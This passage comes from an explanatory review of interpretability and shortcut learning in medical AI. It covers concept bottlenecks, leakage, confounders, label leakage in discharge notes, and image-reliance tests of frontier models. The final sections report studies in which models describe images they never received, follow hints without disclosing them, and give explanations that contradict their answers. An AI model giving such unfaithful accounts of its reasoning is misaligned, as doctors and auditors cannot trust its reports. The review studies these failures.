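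This protection depends on how the model predicts the concepts. If patients at one hospital have more bone spurs, the first part of the model can learn to recognise the hospital and use it to predict "bone spur". Koh and colleagues acknowledge that concept accuracy can still look high if the test data contain the same pattern. A readable stage shows a doctor which signs the network reported, but not what in the image led it to report them.

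### Correcting a concept

A doctor who disagrees with a predicted concept can overwrite it, and the second part then calculates a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Replacing two of the ten lowered the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The simulation used perfect corrections and involved no doctors, so it doesn't show how much the error would fall in a busy clinic.

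When the researchers corrected all ten concepts, the independently trained model did best, because its second part had learned from recorded values. In a joint model with *λ* set to only 0.01, corrections slightly increased the error because the model's units no longer matched their labels closely enough for a correct value to help.

Auditors can also use a readable stage to test what a system relies on. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) describes a system that grades knees from 0 to 4. When its developers withheld the evidence about joint space, the share of grade 4 knees it recognised fell from 88% to 0%, and the share of grade 3 knees from 76% to 19%. This strong reliance is appropriate because loss of joint space largely defines the higher grades.

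The same system graded bone spurs poorly. Its agreement with human labels averaged 0.38 across four parts of the knee, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one part, agreement fell from 0.67 on the validation images to 0.10 on the 75 test images, so a doctor shouldn't trust that bone-spur grade even though it is easy to read.

### When a concept score carries something else

The main objection to concept bottlenecks is leakage, which means that a concept's score contains information beyond the concept itself. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found it in the knee X-rays. They trained models with only one concept and compared them with a model that received the recorded value of that concept. The table shows the typical error in the grade:

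| Concepts available | Joint training | Independent training | Recorded values |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the ten | 0.44–0.50 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.59–0.80 |
| All ten | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.16 |

For each of the ten concepts, the jointly trained model did much better than the recorded value. Its number for a single concept was almost as useful as a full set of ten, so that number must have contained information about much more than the sign it was named after. The independently trained models did about as well as the recorded values, as they should. The researchers used the same *λ* as Koh and colleagues, and a larger value might have reduced the leakage.

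A unit can carry extra information because its output is a continuous score, not a yes or no. Suppose pneumonia is more common on the ward that uses metal markers, and a model has one concept, "opaque lung". In this invented example, the four kinds of patient are equally common:

| Lung | Marker | Concept score | Share with pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | Yes | 0.95 | 90% |
| Opaque | No | 0.75 | 50% |
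| Clear | Yes | 0.25 | 30% |
| Clear | No | 0.05 | 2% |

With a threshold of 0.5, the concept is right for every patient, so checking its accuracy reveals no problem. But the exact score also indicates whether the X-ray has a marker, and the second part can learn to use this to report all four risks. If the second part received only the true concept, it would report 70% for every opaque lung and 16% for every clear one.

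If a doctor examines an opaque lung without a marker and confirms that it is opaque, the score rises from 0.75 to 1. The nearest score in training was 0.95, so the reported risk jumps from 50% to about 90%, even though the doctor agreed with the network.

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the label that the exact scores add to the yes-or-no values. Leakage is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. In the example, knowing whether the lung is opaque leaves 0.76 bits of uncertainty about pneumonia. Knowing the exact score as well reduces that uncertainty by 0.13 bits, which is the leakage.

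Researchers have to estimate this quantity for real images. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues found in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) that the stability of their estimates depended on the classifier they used. They tested their measure mainly on synthetic data. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes a test that starts with the concepts least related to the label. If the learned scores for these concepts predict the label better than the concepts' true values do, the scores are leaking.

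### Is some leakage acceptable?

Developers can prevent this kind of leakage by rounding each score to yes or no before the second part receives it, or reduce it by training the parts independently. Either remedy can make the model much less accurate if the list of concepts is incomplete.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, and that it can be harmless if corrections still work. One experiment used bird photographs with only 22 concepts, instead of the 112 in Koh and colleagues' study. An independently trained bottleneck identified 47.6% of the birds. A model with 500 additional unnamed units identified 73.3%, and its concepts were almost equally accurate.

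This leaky model's training included an extra penalty equal to the model's error when all the concepts have their true values. With the penalty, correcting concepts improved the model's answers, and it weighted the concepts much as the strict bottleneck did. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most important inputs, compared with 2.0 without the penalty.

The results show that a leaky model can respond sensibly to corrections, at least for birds. They are less reassuring about shortcuts, because 500 unnamed units have more than enough capacity to encode which hospital or scanner an image came from. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that shortcuts are a legitimate concern, but regards them as a general problem of neural networks and doesn't try to solve it.

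The penalty also assumes that someone corrects every concept, but a doctor may have time for only one or two. Suppose a model overestimates the narrowing of a joint and underestimates its bone spurs. If the two mistakes cancel out, correcting only one makes the grade less accurate. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that corrections can do arbitrarily large harm on average over all patients, even when a model comes arbitrarily close to meeting Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions for harmless leakage.

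In their experiments, Espinosa Zarlenga's penalty reduced the harm from correcting all the concepts but didn't reliably prevent harm from correcting only some of them. They added a second penalty for each correction that increases the error. Together, the two penalties made harmful corrections rarer and less severe without reducing accuracy.

### Separating the disease from the confounder

Developers who already know the confounder can reserve a separate part of the representation for it. Müller and Berens tested this with networks that reduce each image to four numbers. Two are for predicting the disease and two for predicting the confounder, and training discourages the two pairs from sharing information. Fel and colleagues penalized reliance on the chest drain but left information about it in the representation.

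The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, the network decides whether a handwritten digit is below 5, and the confounder is the thickness of the pen stroke. In the second, it detects fluid around the lungs in Stanford X-rays, and the confounder is the patient's sex. In the third, it detects drusen, small deposits under the retina, in OCT scans. The researchers created the confounder for this task by filtering some of the images to imitate noise.

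In the training data, the confounder matched the label in 95% of cases. They compared several remedies with ordinary training:

- **Rebalancing** shows the network the rare combinations more often, such as women with fluid if most training patients with fluid are men.
- **Adversarial training** uses one shared representation and a second classifier that tries to read the confounder from it. The network learns to make that classifier fail.
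- **Distance correlation** measures whether images that are far apart in the disease numbers also tend to be far apart in the confounder numbers. Training penalises such a link.
- **Mutual information** measures how much one pair of numbers reveals about the other. An extra network estimates it by learning to distinguish real combinations from shuffled ones.
- **Maximum mean discrepancy** compares the overall distributions of the two pairs of numbers, and training penalises any difference.

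The table shows the AUC on test data in which the researchers reversed the link between confounder and label. The last column shows how often another classifier correctly predicted the patient's sex from the numbers meant to represent disease. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Method | Digits | Fluid | Drusen | Sex identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
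| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial training | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |

Mutual information and the combination of distance correlation with rebalancing worked best. The combination was much faster, taking 3 minutes to train on the X-rays compared with 52 for mutual information. Rebalancing alone did almost as well on the X-rays, although a classifier could still identify the patient's sex fairly often.

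Müller and Berens suggest that maximum mean discrepancy may have failed because it is sensitive to how the numbers are distributed. A simpler possible explanation is that their formula gives zero whenever the two pairs have the same distribution, including when one pair is an exact copy of the other. The penalty can therefore reward a network for storing the confounder twice.

These methods require a label for the confounder on every training image, and the benchmark included only one confounder per task. After information about sex is removed from the disease numbers, they may still contain information about the scanner. A doctor also can't read those numbers as they could a tissue map or a list of concepts. The benefits also depended on how strongly the confounder was linked to the label. For the digits, the methods made little difference until the two matched in more than 85% of cases.

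### The price of a readable stage

Someone has to label examples to train the middle stage. For De Fauw and colleagues, eye specialists marked tissue slice by slice, and a senior colleague with over ten years' experience checked their work. Koh and colleagues used signs that radiologists had already recorded for a research project, but few hospitals have such records for tens of thousands of patients. Koh and colleagues point out that adding labels may take little extra work if a doctor has to look at each image anyway.

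The labels can also be wrong. *ClinNet* (2026) notes that doctors often disagree about arthritis grades, especially in the early stages, when changes are subtle. A bottleneck trained on one radiologist's judgments of such changes will reproduce some of that radiologist's mistakes.

The other drawback is that useful features nobody has named are lost. De Fauw and colleagues' map gives each point a single label, which removes much of the scanner's contrast but also any fine texture within a tissue. They warn that the system may not suit diagnoses that depend on this kind of detail, and suggest adding channels to the map, such as one for the degree of inflammation. The knee model avoided most of this loss because doctors define the arthritis grade by the signs on its list. The ten recorded signs predicted the grade with an error of only 0.16. For a disease whose visible signs are only partly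 known, a strict bottleneck could be much less accurate than an end-to-end network.

Developers can avoid that loss by using human knowledge to guide training without forcing every prediction through named concepts. *Beyond Classification* (Bai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that a standard vision transformer could classify breast ultrasound images reliably while giving its highest scores to patches outside the lesion. The paper compared three kinds of additional pretraining: matching altered copies of the same image, outlining lesions, and pairing images with medical text. All three moved the network's attention towards the lesions, and text worked best.

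The text was a short description based on each image's diagnosis, so doctors did not have to add new labels. But the network can still use any feature.

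## Models that read clinical notes and answer medical questions

Highlighted features are easier to identify in text than in images, because an auditor can read a highlighted word but has to work out what an image patch shows. It can still be hard to decide whether the word is a shortcut, because clinical notes mix observations about patients with decisions about them.

*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in a model that predicts whether patients will go home the day after planned spine surgery. Hospitals want such predictions to help plan beds and staff. The data covered 1,956 operations at one medical centre, and 438 of the patients went home the next day.

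### When a note contains the answer

On the day of the operation, a doctor may write "anticipate discharge tomorrow". A model can predict the discharge correctly by finding that phrase, without learning anything about which patients recover quickly. This is label leakage, where the input contains information that exists only because someone already knows or has decided the outcome.

The researchers first tried to prevent leakage by filtering the notes by date. For patients who went home the day after surgery, they kept only notes from the day of surgery. For everyone else, they dropped notes written on the day before discharge or later. This filter can't remove a discharge plan that a doctor wrote down early. It may even have strengthened the clue if the data included notes from after the day of surgery for patients with longer stays. Doctors are most likely to write "home tomorrow" on the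 day before discharge, and the filter keeps that day's notes only for patients with the shortest stay.

### Finding the words and masking them

The team trained BioClinicalBERT, a language model pretrained on clinical text, to predict discharge from the notes. They used SHAP to calculate how much each word contributed to the predictions. SHAP compares the prediction with and without a word, repeats this with different selections of the other words, and averages the differences.

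Suppose a model predicts a 20% chance of discharge when "home" and "tomorrow" are both hidden, 40% when only "home" is visible, 30% when only "tomorrow" is visible, and 80% when both are. Adding "home" raises the prediction by 20 points if "tomorrow" is hidden and by 50 if it is visible, so "home" contributes 35 points on average. By the same calculation, "tomorrow" contributes 25 points, and the two contributions add up to the full 60-point rise from 20% to 80%.

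Words such as "discharge" and its abbreviation "dc" were among the largest contributors to the model's output, despite the date filter. SHAP measures how the output changes when words are removed, so this is evidence that the model relied on these words and didn't merely encode them.

The researchers flagged words that had among the highest average contributions and were also on a list of discharge-related terms prepared beforehand. They replaced the flagged words in the training notes with a blank token and trained the same kind of model again. In the paper's example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" loses only the word "tomorrow", so a reader can still guess the plan. The audit also leaves in any influential word that nobody thought to put on the list.

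### Is the lower score more truthful?

The team left the test notes unmasked, so the differences in this table come from what the two models had learned:

| | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Next-day discharges found | 68% | 57% |
| Predicted discharges that were correct | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. For every 100 patients who went home the next day, the retrained model correctly predicted 11 fewer discharges than the original, but its false predictions of discharge fell from about 43 to 29.

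The lower AUC is probably closer to how well the model could predict discharge before anyone had decided on it. But it may still be too high, because the retrained model could infer the plan from words the team hadn't masked. Masking may also have removed legitimate evidence, such as a surgeon's expectation on the day of the operation, which Cho and colleagues acknowledge their method doesn't separate from leakage. The higher AUC is the relevant one if a bed manager only wants software to find existing plans in the notes.

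The researchers didn't test masking random words instead, so the better probabilities may not come from masking discharge words in particular. The drop in AUC could also be due to chance. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), an earlier paper on the same operations, had only 88 next-day discharges in its test set. The notes weren't essential, since a model that used only coded data, mainly procedure codes and demographics, had an AUC of 0.95.

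The earlier paper also shows a practical drawback of masking. When the team combined masked notes with coded data, the AUCs stayed around 0.9, but three of four classifiers no longer gave any patient a probability above 50%, so a hospital using that threshold would have received no predictions of discharge from them. The Brier score of one of the three improved from 0.09 to 0.02, but this comparison is doubtful. A classifier that predicts that every patient will stay has an accuracy equal to the share who do. That share was 96% after masking and 78% before, so the two sets of results seem to come from different mixes of patients, and a rarer outcome lowers the Brier score by itself.

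### Medical questions without the image

Larger language models answer questions about images as well as text. Gu (2025) describes six stress tests of such models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now several generations old. Nature Medicine published the study in June 2026 as *Evaluating the robustness and readiness of large frontier models in health AI applications*, but the figures here are from the 2025 preprint.

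The main questions were multiple-choice cases from two medical journals, JAMA and the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM). The team also selected NEJM questions that should be impossible to answer without the image. These had five options, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Each cell shows accuracy before and after the change:

| Change | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| JAMA: remove the image | 86.6% → 82.9% | 84.8% → 74.9% |
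| NEJM: remove the image | 80.9% → 67.6% | 80.0% → 65.0% |
| NEJM, image needed: remove the image | 66.3% → 37.7% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| Without the image: reorder the options | 37.7% → 32.0% | 37.1% → 33.1% |
| Without the image: replace all four wrong options | 37.7% → 20.0% | 37.1% → 17.1% |
| With the image: replace all four wrong options | 66.3% → 90.9% | 67.4% → 92.6% |
| Swap in an image of another disease on the list | 83.3% → 51.7% | 80.8% → 47.5% |

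GPT-4o, an older model, usually refused to answer questions that needed an image when the image was missing, which is what a doctor would want. It therefore got only 3.4% of them right.

The effect of reordering is uncertain, since the percentages imply only 175 questions and GPT-5 answered ten fewer correctly after it. Replacing the four wrong options had a much larger effect, lowering both models' accuracy to about chance. In the published examples, the question is just "What is the diagnosis?", so a model without the image has only the five options to go on.

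The original options must therefore have contained clues to the right answer. One possibility is that the right answer tends to differ from the wrong ones in some way. *MedQA-MM* (2026) reports that a small language model trained on answer options alone scored 34% on NEJM image questions, and that another scored 56% when it also had the question text. The other possibility is that a model was trained on these quizzes, which are public, and recognised the questions from their lists of options.

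In another variation, the team replaced one wrong option with "unknown", the sensible choice when there is no image. GPT-5 instead picked the original diagnosis slightly more often, 42.9% of the time. Some rise was likely because it had one fewer wrong diagnosis to choose from.

### What a right answer leaves open

If a model answers correctly without the image, the text is enough for that question. The model may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor who could guess a diagnosis from the patient's history may still look at the X-ray. To test whether the model relies on the image, someone has to change the image and see whether the answer changes.

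The last row of the table comes closest to such a test. Swapping the image made a different option correct, so a model that ignored the image and repeated its earlier answers would have got nearly everything wrong. GPT-5 was right 51.7% of the time. The study presents the drop as evidence of shortcuts, but the remaining accuracy is also good evidence that GPT-5 used the image in many cases. The new images came from an internet search, and some may have been harder to interpret than the originals, although the researchers checked them.

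Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* why training can leave a model ignoring images. They prove that the lowest possible loss is higher without the image than with it, and that the gap equals the information the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the image always shows which is right. Using the image then lowers the average loss by 0.69 if the question gives no hint of the answer, but by only 0.06 if the question already makes one answer 99% likely.

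Ordinary training data also contain no questions with a missing or wrong image, so training doesn't teach the model to decline them. The team added questions with blank or mismatched images and made refusal the correct response. Across 15 training runs on ten open models, the models answered 3–18% of such questions as if they had the right image, down from 45–88%. But they also began to refuse some questions with valid images, up to 25% of them for one model.

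Label leakage can also make an image look unnecessary. *ModaLens* (2026) reported 91.3% accuracy on questions about chest X-rays with the radiologist's report alone and 93.1% with both the report and the image. The correct answers came from the reports, so the image could add little.

### The same tests on newer models

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six sets of questions, three of them medical. GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. In a separate test, more than 60% of the time, newer models confidently described images they had never received. The team also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. Without any images, the model beat radiologists by an average of more than 10% on new questions from the same collection.

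When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Developers often identify questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess, so they probably miss some of these questions.

The team then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23% of the microscopy questions, and GPT-5.1's accuracy with images fell from 61.5% on the full set to 15.4% on the remainder, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter probably leaves many questions whose wording suggests a wrong answer, so the new score may understate how well the model reads images.

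By August 2026, researchers had tested GPT-5.6 Sol on Polish medical exam questions with and without their images. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) reports that adding the image raised accuracy from 43% to 72% on questions where the image was important, and from 82% to 84% on the others. The model clearly benefits from images, but 43% is still much higher than one would hope without an important image.

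Small changes that shouldn't matter can alter a model's answer. According to *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026), GPT-5.4 changed its answer about the location of a brain lesion in 12–14% of cases when researchers swapped the option labels or reworded the question, and in 22–28% when they reversed the order of the MRI images.

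Some tests of still newer models measure accuracy rather than reliance. In *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, Lynch (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 photographs of 200 biopsy-confirmed skin growths. Each model chose the right diagnosis from six options for 42% of the growths. An image network from 2015, retrained on public skin photographs, was right for 62%. High scores on exam questions are therefore a poor guide to how well a model reads images.

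### Auditing a model through its answers

The developers of GPT, Claude and Gemini don't publish the weights, so outsiders can't probe these models' activations, search them for sparse features or train an image generator against them, as DeGrave and colleagues did with skin-cancer classifiers. Outsiders can still change an input, repeat the question and compare the answers. This can show that a model relies on a feature, but only if the auditor thought to change that feature.

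An audit's result can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) told three models that an image was attached when there was none, and varied the patient's age, sex and race. GPT-5.4 named a disease at least some of the time for all 36 combinations of patient and image type, Claude Opus 4.7 for six, and Gemini 3.1 Pro only rarely. Claude diagnosed melanoma in 94 of 100 replies when a 65-year-old white man asked about a "skin mole", but refused all 100 times when he asked about a "skin lesion", so an auditor who had tried only the second wording would have missed the problem.

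Outsiders can also record what a model does before it answers. In *KlinikeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 5 reached the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but completed all the required clinical actions in only 44.1%. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 87.4% and 39.3%. A model that skips a required test answers without that test's result, though this doesn't prove that its diagnosis came from a shortcut.

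Models with open weights can be checked further because researchers can read their activations. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) took images that Google's MedGemma had interpreted correctly and gradually blurred them or added noise. When MedGemma's accuracy had fallen to what it could get by always giving the same answer, it still answered in 16% to 100% of cases, depending on the images, instead of abstaining. Probes of its activations predicted whether it would answer or abstain with AUCs of 0.895 to 0.994. Hospital software might use these predictions as a warning, but a probe doesn't show what evidence an answer rests on.

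### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models explain their answers in writing, which could make an audit unnecessary if the explanations revealed what influenced the answers. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, by giving three closed models 100 medical exam questions and adding a hint that named a wrong option as correct.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
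|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Mentioned the hint in the explanation | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

The hint clearly changed the answers, yet it hardly ever appeared in two of the models' explanations. Following a hint can be reasonable, since a user who states the answer may know it, but a doctor reading an explanation that omits the hint would think the answer rested on the patient's symptoms.

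The researchers also asked the models to quote the part of the question behind each step of their reasoning, then deleted one quoted part at a time. Only about 10% of deletions changed the answer. This is weaker evidence because exam questions often contain several clues to the same diagnosis, so a model may use a clue without needing it. Afolabi and colleagues therefore treat the 10% as a lower bound. They also conclude that deletions helped more often than they harmed, but this compares a rate among a small number of wrong answers with a rate among a much larger number of right ones, and average accuracy fell by one to five points. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) calls the study workshop-scale and notes that it covers only multiple-choice questions.

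In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) got a similar result with six other models. Removing a clinical concept that a model had cited changed its answer only 23.3% of the time. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), which the researchers see as a sign of shortcuts. But easy questions may contain more clues than a model needs, and a model may change an uncertain answer even when the same question is repeated. In their worked example, removing "DiGeorge syndrome" changed the answer, although the case summary never mentions that syndrome.

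Written reasoning can still give an auditor something to test. If a hint appears in the reasoning, the auditor can remove it from the question and ask again. The model may also have used a hint that doesn't appear there. Explanations can also contradict the answers they accompany. Vohra found that in 62 of the 94 cases where Claude diagnosed melanoma without an image, it wrote in its reasoning that the image was missing. Someone reading only the explanations might have counted these replies as refusals, while software reading the diagnosis field would have recorded a melanoma.
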